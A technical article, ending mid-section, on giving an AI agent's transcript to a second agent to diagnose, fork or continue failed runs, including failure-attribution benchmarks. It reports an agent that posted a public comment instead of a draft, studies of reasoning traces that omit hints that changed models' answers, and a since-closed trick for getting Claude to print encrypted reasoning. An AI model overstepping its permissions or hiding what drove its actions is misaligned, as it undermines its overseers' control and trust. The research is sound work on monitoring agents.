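# Giving one AI agent's transcript to a second agent that debugs or continues its work

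## What an agent transcript is and what a second agent can do with it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task in many steps without a person deciding each one. The software around the model keeps an ordered record of the instructions, the text the model wrote, the tools it called and what those tools returned. This record is the agent's transcript, which researchers also call a trace, a trajectory or a log.

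A developer can give the transcript to a second agent, which may be the same model in a fresh session or a different model from another company. The second agent may be asked to work out why the first agent failed, try again from an earlier step, or finish work the first agent left undone.

### How an agent runs

A language model on its own can only take in text and produce text, so it relies on a program called the harness to do things like open files. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries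 the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a final message.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a short example, the agent runs a test suite and sees three failures, reads two files, edits one, reruns the tests, and reports that all three now pass.

Codex resends the whole conversation with every query, so each prompt is an exact prefix of the next. Within a run, the model's only record of earlier steps is therefore what the harness sends back to it. A handoff can work because a second model that receives the transcript starts with nearly the same material the first model would have had at its next step.

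That material keeps growing, but a model can take in only a limited amount at once. This limit, called the context window, covers both the prompt and the reply. Bolin notes that an agent could use up the window by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Before the window fills, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter version, a process developers call compaction.

### The transcript as a sequence

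Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) divides the information in each step into the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it actually took, and the observation it received from the environment.

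A simpler notation is enough here. Let x stand for the instructions, aₜ for everything the model wrote at step t (its reasoning and its tool call together), and oₜ for what the tool returned. A run of n steps is then the sequence

(x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₙ)

which ends without an observation because the last action is a message to the user. The prefix before step k is everything that came earlier:

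hₖ = (x, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ₋₁, oₖ₋₁)

The model chooses aₖ based on hₖ, usually with some randomness, so two runs that start from the same prefix can diverge immediately. One success after a restart is therefore weak evidence that the restart repaired anything.

The following run is invented. A user asks an agent to repair a small shop program so that all twelve of its tests pass.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
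|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs all twelve tests | Eleven pass. The test of the order total fails: expected 90, got 100. Further down, a warning that `discount.py` calls an outdated function |
| 2 | Writes that the failure comes from `discount.py` and opens that file | The file's contents, which correctly take 10% off a price |
| 3 | Replaces the outdated function in `discount.py` | Confirmation that the file is saved |
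| 4 | Runs only the four tests that belong to `discount.py` | Four pass, no warning |
| 5 | Writes that it has fixed the bug and the tests pass | Nothing; the run ends |

The bug is in `cart.py`, which never applies the discount to the order. The agent mistook an unrelated warning for the cause of the failure, cleaned up a file that already worked, and then ran tests that could not reveal the bug. The order total test still fails.

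### Reading, forking and continuing

The second agent can read the whole transcript to find where the work went wrong. A good answer is step 2, where the first agent blamed `discount.py` although the failed test concerned the order total. But a reader could also make a case for step 3, the first change to the wrong file, or step 4, which hid the failure, so it is unclear whether there is a single correct answer.

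Running the agent again can help locate where a run went wrong. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) scores a point in a run by the share of fresh continuations from that point that succeed. In one case, which resembles the invented run, an agent was repairing a spacing bug in Matplotlib, a Python plotting library. Nine of 32 continuations from step 5 succeeded. At step 6 the agent turned to a different part of the code, assuming the spacing must be handled there, and none of the 32 continuations from that point succeeded. The command it ran at step 6 was a harmless file search, and the damage came from committing to a wrong hypothesis. Three AI judges instead identified step 17 as the point of failure, because the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full there. A developer who trusted them and restarted the run just before step 17 would probably have restarted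 too late.

In other runs, the success rate falls gradually. In a repair of SymPy, a Python algebra library, it fell over some twenty steps while the agent pursued one mistaken idea. Such a run may not have a single step where it went wrong.

In **forking**, the second agent receives only a prefix of the transcript and continues from there in a new session, leaving the original unchanged. In the invented run, the natural prefix is h₂, which holds the user's request, the first test run and its output. That output still includes the misleading warning, so the second agent might repeat the mistake. A developer can add a hint, such as a note that the warning is unrelated to the failure. *TraceGraph* (2026) describes an experiment built on this choice. When a detector flags a coding agent as trapped, the system continues from the same point with no change, with more randomness in the model's choices,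 or with a short diagnostic note drawn from the agent's recent log.

A second agent that **continues** the work takes over where the first stopped, with the full transcript available. It doesn't need to repeat the first test run or reread `discount.py`. If it reruns all twelve tests, it will see the order total test fail and may then open `cart.py`. But the transcript also contains the first agent's confident statement that the job is done, and the second agent has to doubt that statement before it will rerun anything.

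A single system can combine these uses. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to first check a diagnosis against the trajectory. If the trajectory supports the diagnosis, the model rolls the run back to the earliest checkpoint where the failure began and supplies guidance for a new attempt. Otherwise, the model either reuses guidance from an earlier rollback or lets the run continue.

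### What the transcript leaves out

The largest omission from a transcript is the state of the world. Anthropic separates the transcript from the outcome, using the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run by announcing a successful booking. The outcome is whether the booking exists in the airline's database. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main product is often the code on the user's machine, and that its closing message only signals the end of the turn.

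This matters most for forking. Suppose the developer forks the invented run before step 2. The new session's conversation doesn't include the edit to `discount.py`, but the edit is still on the disk. Anthropic's *Work with sessions* warns that a fork in its toolkit copies the conversation but not the files, so changes made by one session are visible to any other session in the same directory. A faithful restart has to restore both the conversation and the files. *TraceGraph* saves the agent's workspace together with the conversation prefix, and *ReplayRCA* (2026) resets the environment to its exact state before the chosen step. Restoring either kind of snapshot would not unsend an email or reverse a payment. Even a second agent that continues from the end may find that somebody has changed the files in the meantime.

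Reasoning may be missing too. Vendors can withhold it, and Bolin shows Codex storing it as a readable summary beside an encrypted block.

A transcript can also lack details that the harness cut or condensed. Anthropic cautions that compaction may lose specific instructions from early in a conversation. Similarly, when a Claude Code agent delegates a subtask to a subagent, the parent receives only the subagent's final response, so the parent's transcript omits the work behind it. In the invented run, a reasonable summary might be "ran the tests, updated `discount.py`, tests pass", which would omit the line "expected 90, got 100", the best clue that the agent repaired the wrong file.

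### How far to believe the reasoning

Even when the transcript includes the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while thinking before it acts or answers, it may not fully explain why the agent acted as it did. The trace is also output from the same model, and it can omit some of what determined the action.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether models' reasoning acknowledges hints that change their answers. He gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and inserted hints towards particular answers. Among the cases in which a hint changed the answer, the share where the reasoning acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The exact figures are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword count also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of thinking texts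 but only about 28.6% of final answers, which suggests that a second agent would miss much of this information if it saw only the answers. These were exam questions, though, and the results might differ for long agent runs.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) studies a setting closer to agents at work, using a poker simulator that supplies a reference action for every decision. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, acted against its own stated decision only 0.7% of the time. But in about a third of the errors that Wang could interpret, the model had plausible numbers and the correct rule, yet stated a decision that did not follow from them. Almost all of these decisions were too cautious. A second agent can thus put more trust in a plainly stated decision than in the argument for it. It also has to read carefully to identify that decision. When Wang used a crude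 program to extract decisions from free text, the apparent mismatch between stated decisions and actions rose to 26.4%, mostly because the program picked out options that the model had mentioned in passing.

Reasoning traces can still affect what a model does. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had two small Qwen models move files whose locks kept changing. When the researchers replaced the models' reasoning with reasoning written for a history that differed in one lock, the models acted on the replacement, even when it contradicted their own history. Old notes could also mislead. In 75 cases, a note correctly described a file as unlocked, but a later event locked it. Without fresh reasoning, the smaller model moved the locked file 31 times with its notes and 10 times without them. With both its notes and fresh reasoning, it did so 21 times. The models were reading their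 own notes in a toy environment, so the numbers do not carry over to a handoff between large models, but the risk of being misled plausibly does. A second agent that inherits the sentence "the failure comes from `discount.py`" may act on it without checking the test output.

### Earlier work and open questions

The idea of having a model review its own record is a few years old. *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026) describes part of its development: ReAct agents alternated written thoughts with actions, which produced a readable record, and Self-Refine agents reviewed and corrected their own reasoning before giving a final output. In Reflexion (2023), an agent wrote a reflection after each failed attempt and stored it in memory for the next one. Huo and colleagues credit Reflexion with establishing the basic mechanism of repair through feedback,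 without changing the model's weights. Other systems of the period used a separate agent as a critic, which exchanged messages with planners and coders. Later sections report more recent measurements, on longer runs and with second agents that did not write the record they are reading.

The first question is whether the transcript helps. A second agent that starts from the files alone would inherit neither the first agent's discoveries nor its mistakes. If the transcript does help, the next question is whether to provide all of it, a summary, or a version without the first agent's opinions. Huo and colleagues observe that a long run can exceed a hundred thousand tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure, and that a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50.

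The second agent's diagnosis may be wrong. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) calls diagnosis of a raw trace in one pass "inherently unreliable", because language models struggle with long inputs, are sensitive to where information appears in the text, and lose track of how steps depend on one another. That verdict supports the paper's own, more structured method, so it isn't disinterested, but experiments can settle whether it holds.

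## Resuming and forking a session in coding tools

Most coding tools can reopen an old transcript, or branch off from it, with a single command, but the commands differ in what they restore. The main example here is the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the same machinery as Claude Code, because Anthropic documents its session functions in detail.

### Continue, resume and fork

As an agent works, the toolkit writes its transcript to disk as a text file with one JSON record per line. The file is stored under `~/.claude/projects`, in a folder named after the agent's working directory, so the transcript of a run in `/Users/me/proj` is stored in `-Users-me-proj`. A second agent with access to the folder can open the file like any other. The toolkit also has functions that list stored sessions and return their messages.

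**Continue** reopens the most recent session in the current directory and adds to it. **Resume** does the same for a session the developer picks by ID. Anthropic suggests resuming runs that stopped at a limit on turns or spending, which the developer can then raise. **Fork** copies the history into a new session with its own ID and leaves the original unchanged. In Anthropic's example, an agent has analysed a program's login module, and the developer forks the session to try one login method, then resumes the original to try another, so both attempts start from the same analysis.

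A fork is usually safer for debugging. If the developer resumes the session to ask why the agent opened `discount.py`, the question and answer become part of the transcript they are investigating.

Resuming can also fail without the developer noticing. A resume call sometimes gives the second agent a fresh session with no history, most often because the developer ran it from the wrong directory. Since version 2.1.223, Claude Code can resume a session from any directory on the same machine, but moving to another machine still requires a copy of the session file or shared storage. Alternatively, Anthropic suggests saving the results that matter and putting them in a fresh session's prompt. It considers this often more robust than moving transcripts.

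### What a fork carries over

Take the invented run again. The developer forks it at the end and writes that the order total test still fails.

The harness first copies the conversation, from the user's request to the first agent's claim that the tests pass.

Next, the harness sets up the tools and permissions. In the Claude Agent SDK, the new call specifies them. In Anthropic's examples, the call that starts the analysis lists only tools for reading and searching, and the call that resumes it also lists tools for editing and writing. By contrast, Anthropic says that a session resumed from Claude Code's command line gets its agent's tools back if Claude Code can still find that agent's definition. Otherwise, the session starts with the default tools and a warning.

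In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent proposes changes without making them. A session that ended in plan mode normally reopens in that mode from the session picker. Anthropic notes that Claude Code doesn't restore plan mode if the user also asks for a fork, so someone who forks a planning session just to ask a question may get an agent that can edit files.

The model then receives the copied conversation with the new message at the end and chooses its next action. A fork doesn't copy files, so that action affects the directory as it is now. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that if the developer has switched to another branch of the code, the agent sees the new branch's files, but the conversation stays the same.

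Running programs don't carry over either. If the first agent started a web server, the server and its port belong to the process that started them. The transcript may show a server on port 3000 that stopped hours ago, so a careful second agent checks that such programs are still running before relying on them.

### Two forks in one directory

Suppose the developer makes two forks of the invented run to compare repairs, and both work in the same directory. Fork B opens `cart.py`, sees that it never applies the discount, and decides to apply it in `checkout.py`. Meanwhile, fork A adds the discount to `cart.py`, reruns the tests and sees all twelve pass before fork B saves its change to `checkout.py`.

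Either repair would have worked alone, but together they take 10% off twice, and the order total falls to 81. Fork B now gets "expected 90, got 81", and nothing in its transcript explains the number, because the version of `cart.py` it read had no discount. It may well go back to looking for a bug in `discount.py`. Fork A's transcript ends with a passing test run, though the same test would now fail. A third agent that read only one of the transcripts would have trouble working out what happened.

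Git worktrees give each branch of the code its own directory, and Anthropic suggests using them to run sessions in parallel. They separate the files, but two forks can still write to the same database. The Claude Agent SDK can also snapshot files and revert an agent's edits, which helps after a bad edit. However, this doesn't isolate two agents from each other while they work, and it doesn't provide the verified restoration that replay experiments aim for.

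### Other tools, and a proposed standard

Forking a conversation in OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, copies the agent's configuration along with the events and some workspace metadata. The new conversation doesn't run until the developer starts it. One use OpenHands gives is investigating a wrong patch that an agent produced during automated testing, while keeping the original run as an audit trail.

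The developer can also swap in an agent with a different model or different tools, unless the fork runs on a remote server. OpenHands suggests forking at a given turn, changing one variable and comparing the outcomes. Because runs vary randomly, this comparison needs more than one fork of each version.

Warp, a terminal with a built-in agent, keeps the selected model and execution profile in the fork. Users can fork from any earlier response, and Warp recommends going back to a point before the errors when a conversation has gone off track. The user has to work out where the errors began, which is difficult.

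A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard that connects code editors to coding agents, would give different tools a common command for forking a session. The idea arose because asking an agent to summarise a conversation adds the request and the summary to the context, which affects later replies. With a fork command, an editor could request the summary in a copy of the session and then close the copy.

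The drafters considered extending the existing command for opening a session but chose a separate command for forking. A new session takes settings such as the agent's tool servers, which are outside programs that supply it with tools. They advise against setting these in a fork, because the first agent had the conversation with other tools. With different tool servers, a second agent could inherit a transcript containing many calls to a tool it doesn't have.

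That reason is now weaker. The drafters first wanted a fork to accept only a session ID, but Claude doesn't retain a session's tool servers, so an editor could not have forked an inactive session properly. In December 2025 they let the fork command take the same options as the command that loads an old session, including tool servers. A fork still differs from a load in that it can start from an earlier position.

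The drafters added that ability in November 2026. The agent announces the positions at which it can fork, and the editor picks one. If the editor asks for any other position, the agent must return an error rather than copy the whole session. This rule is sensible for debugging, because a full copy would silently include the mistake the fork was meant to leave out. The feature is still marked unstable. Its design was inspired by the Claude Agent SDK, and the drafters say they must validate it against other agents.

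### Giving the transcript to another vendor's agent

A harness can fork its own sessions because it can read its own transcripts, but Claude Code, for example, can't resume a Codex session. Superset's *Switching Between AI Coding Agents Without Losing Context* attributes this to the lack of a vendor-neutral format, because each company stores transcripts in its own way and by default no tool reads another's. A few one-way importers exist, including one that brings a Claude Code conversation into Grok.

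Superset makes software for running several coding agents, and its account promotes its own handoff button but includes some useful tests. Its staff told a codeword to a session in each of five tools, forked the session, and asked the fork to repeat the word. All five forks did. This confirms that a native fork keeps the conversation, but the tests did not check whether it keeps files, permissions or hidden reasoning.

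For most pairs of tools, the developer has to give the second agent the transcript as text. The second agent then reads about the earlier tool calls instead of receiving them as structured turns in its own history. The text may be enough to diagnose a failure if it is complete.

A transcript that a developer copies from the terminal is often incomplete. Many coding agents repeatedly draw over the same screen, so older lines never enter the terminal's history. Superset tested this with a program that displayed 300 known lines this way. Reading the visible screen recovered only 23 of them, even with an allowance of 800 lines, while the raw output stream yielded 253. Superset therefore recommends using the harness's own stored session when one exists.

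### Reasoning that the second agent can't read

The greatest advantage of a native fork over a text transcript is that it can preserve the first agent's reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that when Claude reasons, its reply includes a thinking block with a text field and a signature. The text field holds a summary written by a different model, or is empty, which is the default on newer models. The signature holds the full reasoning, encrypted. The harness sends the block back with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts the signature and restores the reasoning to the prompt.

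A fork on the same model can therefore continue from reasoning that the developer has never seen. An agent from another vendor gets at most a summary of that reasoning, and otherwise gets an empty field beside a long encrypted string. If the developer asks the fork to write out its old reasoning, several recent Claude models may refuse.

OpenAI also withholds raw reasoning, returns summaries only on request, and can supply encrypted reasoning for later calls. Google's *Gemini thinking* similarly describes an encrypted signature and an optional summary. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* compares the signature to a "save state" that lets the model resume its reasoning after a tool call. Tool calls imported from another model may have no signature. A developer can skip the signature check for them, but Google Cloud calls this a last resort because it harms performance. A later section discusses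 a study that measured the effect of switching models.

One reason for the secrecy is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, people could edit the conversation before a thinking block and get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. Newer Claude models therefore check whether anything before the block has changed. The check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but on some slightly older models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

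This gets in the way of some ordinary debugging. Suppose the developer forks the whole invented run and deletes the misleading warning from the first test output. Anthropic's developer guide, *Preserved thinking*, says that editing an earlier message invalidates all the thinking blocks after it. The server rejects the request unless the developer agrees to drop those blocks. Changing the system prompt or the list of tools has the same effect, so a fork with new tools can lose the first agent's reasoning altogether. Anthropic provides a way to add tools partway through without this loss. Adding a hint at the end of the conversation is also safe. By the same logic, a plain fork from an earlier step is safe too, because it leaves everything before the remaining blocks unchanged.

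The rules at the two companies look broadly alike:

| Change in the fork | What happens to earlier reasoning at Anthropic | What happens to it at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| New message at the end | Stays on most recent models | Stays by default since GPT-5.6 |
| Edit to an earlier message | On models with the check, the request fails or later reasoning drops out | Later reasoning drops out, from GPT-6.2 on |
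| Move to a model the vendor ranks higher | Depends on the pair; stays from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.1 | Stays within the same model family |
| Move to a model the vendor ranks lower | Depends on the pair; drops out from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 | Drops out |
| Move to another organisation's account | Drops out for four recent models | Drops out |

A developer who hands a failed run to a cheaper model for diagnosis may therefore lose the reasoning even without changing vendor. Models that run on the developer's own hardware avoid this problem. OpenAI's openly available models, for example, expose their reasoning. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* recommends that harnesses drop that reasoning from the prompt once the model has given a final answer, so anyone who wants it for a later diagnosis needs to save a separate copy.

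### An anecdote about repairing instructions

A second agent can still learn a lot from the visible record. One software developer described giving an agent the transcripts of failed code reviews, along with the reviewing agents' instruction files.

In one case, a reviewing agent used the command line although better tools were available. The second agent compared the failed session with a successful one and found that the reviewing agent had checked for its tools before running the command that lists them. It rewrote the instructions to put that command first. In another case, a reviewing agent made up part of the format for a tool call and, when the call failed, posted a public comment instead of a draft. The second agent added the correct format to the instructions, along with a rule to stop after such a failure.

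In both cases the important evidence was in the tool calls, so hidden reasoning would have mattered little. But this is one developer's anecdote, and the developer doesn't give a count of later runs to show whether the corrections worked or mention any wrong diagnoses. The second agent also described the failed session in the first person, as if it remembered it, though it had only the transcript.

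### Passwords and private data

If an agent opens a settings file with a database password in it, the password goes into the session file and every fork copies it. If the developer then gives the transcript to another company's agent, that company receives the password too. Superset warns about access tokens and database connection strings, and recommends sharing a summary instead of the transcript when a session has included credentials. Someone still has to check that the summary doesn't contain the credentials. The TypeScript version of the Claude Agent SDK lets developers avoid saving a session to disk, but the Python version always saves it.

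Removing a password from an old tool result counts as an edit, so a native fork on the newest models can lose the reasoning that came after that result. An agent from another vendor loses nothing, because it couldn't have used that reasoning anyway.

Anthropic acknowledges that the encrypted reasoning may also contain private information, which nobody can find by inspecting the transcript. On four recent Claude models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it, which gives some protection if a transcript leaks. Reasoning from older models can still work in other accounts, so a developer who shares a transcript from one of those models may unknowingly share private information.

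## Finding the step where a run went wrong: the Who&When benchmark

To fork a failed run before its mistake, a developer has to know where the mistake is. Researchers call this task failure attribution, and many of them test their methods on Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which human experts marked the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced both the task and the benchmark.

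The runs come from multi-agent systems, where several agents with different roles take turns on one problem and leave a shared transcript. In 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team to suit the question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system with five hand-designed agents, and have up to 130 steps. For each run, the second agent has to name the agent at fault and the step where the run went wrong.

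### What counts as the decisive step

A failed run can contain many mistakes, some of them harmless. Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive only if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success.

To put this formally, let R be a failed run, and let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. Replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later actions follow correctly from the change. Call the result Rₜ. The decisive step d is the earliest step at which such a correction rescues the run:

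d = min { t : Z(Rₜ) = 0 }

The responsible agent is whichever agent acted at step d.

In the invented run from earlier, correcting step 2, where the agent blamed `discount.py`, would have saved the repair. Correcting step 4 would have saved it too, because running all twelve tests would have shown the agent that the bug was still there. Since the definition assumes the later actions are correct, almost any mistake made while the task can still be saved counts as decisive. Which step gets picked therefore depends largely on the rule of taking the earliest one.

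Agent accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the second agent names the responsible agent. Step accuracy is the share in which it names step d. Agents are easier to name because there are fewer of them. The Magentic-One runs average about 52 steps, shared among a handful of agents, so the second agent can blame the right agent but pick one of its harmless steps. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave whole Magentic-One transcripts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It named the right agent 59.8% of the time and the right step 6.9% of the time. The agent's name may be enough for rewriting that agent's instructions, but forking the run requires knowing the step.

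### Collecting and labelling the failures

Zhang and colleagues took questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of real-world questions that often require web research, and kept the runs that ended in failure. Three experts on AI agents divided the transcripts among themselves. For each transcript, they recorded the responsible agent, the decisive step and a reason, and flagged any label they doubted. They discussed the doubtful labels until all three agreed, then checked one another's work.

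The labelling took about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per run. To judge a single browsing step, an expert might have to visit the same websites to check whether the information was there. Each expert was unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels. The procedure didn't include correcting a step and rerunning the agents, so each label records the experts' judgement of what would have happened.

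### Three ways to read a transcript

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways for a model to read a failed run:

- **All at once:** the model receives the whole transcript and names the agent and the step in one reply.
- **Step by step:** the model sees one new step at a time and says whether it contains a mistake. The search stops at the first yes.
- **Binary search:** the model says which half of the transcript contains the mistake, receives that half, and repeats until one step is left. A run of 100 steps takes about seven questions.

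These are GPT-4o's results when it did not know the correct answer to the original question:

| Method | Agent, CaptainAgent runs | Agent, Magentic-One runs | Step, CaptainAgent runs | Step, Magentic-One runs | Tokens per Magentic-One run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 34,659 |
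| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% | – |

On the CaptainAgent runs, none of the methods beat the 19.1% accuracy given for guessing the step at random. That figure looks high for runs of that length, and Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues put it at 12.1%. GPT-4o did only slightly better than the lower figure.

Telling GPT-4o the correct answer raised its step-by-step score on the CaptainAgent runs to 25.5%, but its score on the Magentic-One runs fell to 7.0%. Averaged over both sets of runs, with and without the answer, the best agent accuracy was 53.5% and the best step accuracy was 14.2%.

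Seeing the whole transcript helps a model name the agent at fault because it can compare how all the agents behaved. The evidence against one of them may also appear late, after a model reading step by step has already given its answer. Reading step by step helps with naming the step, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because the model doesn't have to search a long text for one detail, which language models often do badly.

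The stopping rule may also matter. The label marks the earliest decisive mistake, and step-by-step reading is biased towards early steps because it stops at the first mistake it finds. But a harmless slip or a false alarm also ends the search, and longer runs offer more chances for either. Accuracy fell with length for all three methods, most sharply for step-by-step reading. On runs of 93 to 130 steps, GPT-4o's step accuracy was close to zero with every method.

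The advantage of reading in increments also depends on the model. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. When it read the transcript all at once, it found the step more often on the CaptainAgent runs (17.5% against 10.6%) but less often on the Magentic-One runs (11.5% against 16.1%).

Zhang and colleagues also tried combining the methods. GPT-4o first read the whole transcript to name the agent at fault, then went through that agent's steps one at a time. Step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs rose to 12.3%, using about 149,000 tokens per run.

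If a guess within five steps of the mistake counts as correct, reading the whole transcript at once scores 43.1% on the Magentic-One runs, and reading it step by step scores 33.6%. This measure treats early and late guesses alike, but the difference matters to a developer who wants to fork the run. Forking three steps too late keeps the mistake, which is worse than repeating a little work by forking three steps too early.

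### Stronger models and structured searches

These GPT-4o results are now old. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted several recent models directly. Step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs ranged from 25.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 39.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On the CaptainAgent runs, it ranged from 42.9% to 52.4%.

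Zheng and colleagues describe the newer models as only modestly better than much smaller open ones on the Magentic-One runs. This understates the gap in their own results, because the best small model they prompted in the same comparison reached only 10.7%. The Magentic-One scores are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests a test set of 28 runs. If so, Opus 4.8 beat the newer Opus 5 by a single run, so the exact ranking means little. Who&When has also been public since 2025, so the newer models may have seen its labels in training.

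Other researchers have tried to improve the search itself. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, start from the problem that a mistake spreads. Once an agent has accepted a wrong fact, its later steps may look wrong only because they build on it, or look reasonable and still carry the error forward. FALAT tries to trace these steps back to their source in four stages:

1. A model writes down how the task should go, based on the question, the agents' roles, their tools and the wrong final answer. It doesn't see the steps in between, so the first agent's reasoning can't sway it. The model then summarises the transcript at several levels of detail and picks out suspicious steps.
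2. The model labels how each suspicious step relates to later ones. A later step may, for example, build on the earlier one, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error.
3. The model ranks the steps that could still have affected the final answer. For the top three, it judges whether the step introduced an error and whether fixing it would have rescued the run.
4. The model compares its choice with the two steps on either side, arguing for and against each, and may change its mind.

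In the invented run, the edit at step 3 builds on the wrong diagnosis at step 2, so FALAT should move the blame from step 3 to step 2. That result is still a model's judgment of the transcript, because FALAT never carries out the hypothetical correction.

With DeepSeek V3.2, FALAT named the right step in 29.1% of the Magentic-One runs. Its main competitor was CHIEF, which builds a graph of causes from the transcript and works backwards through it. Rafi and colleagues write that CHIEF scored 17.0% with the same model, but their results table lists 10.3% with DeepSeek V3.2 and 17.0% with MiniMax 2.5. FALAT scored 25.9% with MiniMax 2.5, so it did better than CHIEF with both models, whichever DeepSeek figure is correct.

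It is less clear that tracing dependencies explains the lead. In tests with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, Rafi and colleagues found that removing the dependency labels lowered step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs by 3.4 points, or about two runs out of 58. Removing the layered summaries lowered it by 5.0 points on those runs and by 10.3 points on the CaptainAgent runs. Removing the written expectation made no difference on the Magentic-One runs but lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on the CaptainAgent runs.

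Rafi and colleagues conclude that a stronger model alone isn't enough. In their comparison, the best directly prompted model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 18.9% on the Magentic-One runs. Several of the models Zheng and colleagues prompted have since passed FALAT's 29.1% without a special search, although on a different selection of runs. A structured search might help those models too, but these comparisons don't test that.

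AgentRx, another system from 2026, generates constraints that a correct run should satisfy and checks the steps against them.

### Learning from failures without step labels

An expert needs half an hour per run to label where it went wrong, while a test suite or a known answer is often enough to show that the run failed. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues built SOAP, a method that learns from failed runs without these labels.

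SOAP uses an open model, whose internal activity researchers can inspect, to read the transcripts. For each step it averages the model's internal state over the step's text, which gives a long list of numbers. It then computes the main directions in which these lists vary across a reference set of failed runs. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so some of these directions describe ordinary steps. A step that fits a selected band of directions poorly gets a high error score:

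S = 1 / (q + ε)

Here q measures how strongly the step lines up with the band, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

On its own this score tends to pick steps that are too late. In one Magentic-One run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent the following steps trying to recover. Failed recoveries can look stranger than the click that made them necessary. SOAP therefore adds to each step's score a share of the scores of later steps that depend on it:

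Final score = S + γB

B is a weighted average of the later steps' scores. The weights come from attention, which measures how much the model draws on one part of a text while processing another. γ sets how much the correction counts.

With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the step in 47.6% of the CaptainAgent runs and 34.5% of the Magentic-One runs. ErrorProbe, the strongest prompting method in the comparison, scored 38.6% and 21.8% with GPT-4o. OAT, which learns from successful runs and looks for departures from them, scored 16.7% and 10.1% with Qwen3.5-9B. SOAP took less than a second per transcript, while CHIEF took about 24 seconds.

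Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used a fifth of the labelled runs to choose settings such as γ and the band, so the process did use some labels. The Magentic-One test set had only 29 runs, so each run changes accuracy by 3.4 points. The correction for later steps helped mainly on the short runs, where it raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%. On the Magentic-One runs, where an early mistake can affect the most later steps, it added about one point, and with a second model the best setting turned it off. Tracing consequences back to causes therefore contributes little to SOAP's success on long transcripts.

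### What happens inside a model that names the wrong step

Zheng and colleagues investigated why a model's answer doesn't identify a mistake that a simple calculation on the model's internal state can locate. They studied seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. For each step, a probe estimated how likely that step was to be the labelled mistake, and the step with the highest estimate became the answer. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best prompting method found the step in 14.3% of the CaptainAgent runs, and the probe found it in 47.6%. On the Magentic-One runs, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%. They call the difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

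Zheng and colleagues explain this in terms of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between positions in the text. As the model is about to answer, some heads attend mostly to the faulty step, while others push the output towards a particular step number. The researchers suspected that the connection between the two groups is weak, so the location of the faulty step often doesn't reach the answer.

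To test this, they took a vote among the heads that locate the mistake and added a matching signal to the heads that write the answer. This change, which they call grafting, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's step accuracy from 14.3% to 30.2% on the CaptainAgent runs and from 7.1% to 10.7% on the Magentic-One runs. The smallest Qwen model improved more on the Magentic-One runs, from 10.7% to 28.6%.

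The probe results don't establish that a model knows where the mistake is. The probes learned from the experts' labels and the prompted models did not, so part of the gap between their scores may come from the probes learning what these annotators tend to mark. Grafting is better evidence because it changes the model's own answer, but Zheng and colleagues also used labels to choose which heads to use. Still, their results show that small models hold useful information about the mistake that prompting fails to bring out. It is unknown whether the same is true of a model like Opus 5, since nobody outside Anthropic can probe it this way.

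### Do the labels reward diagnosis?

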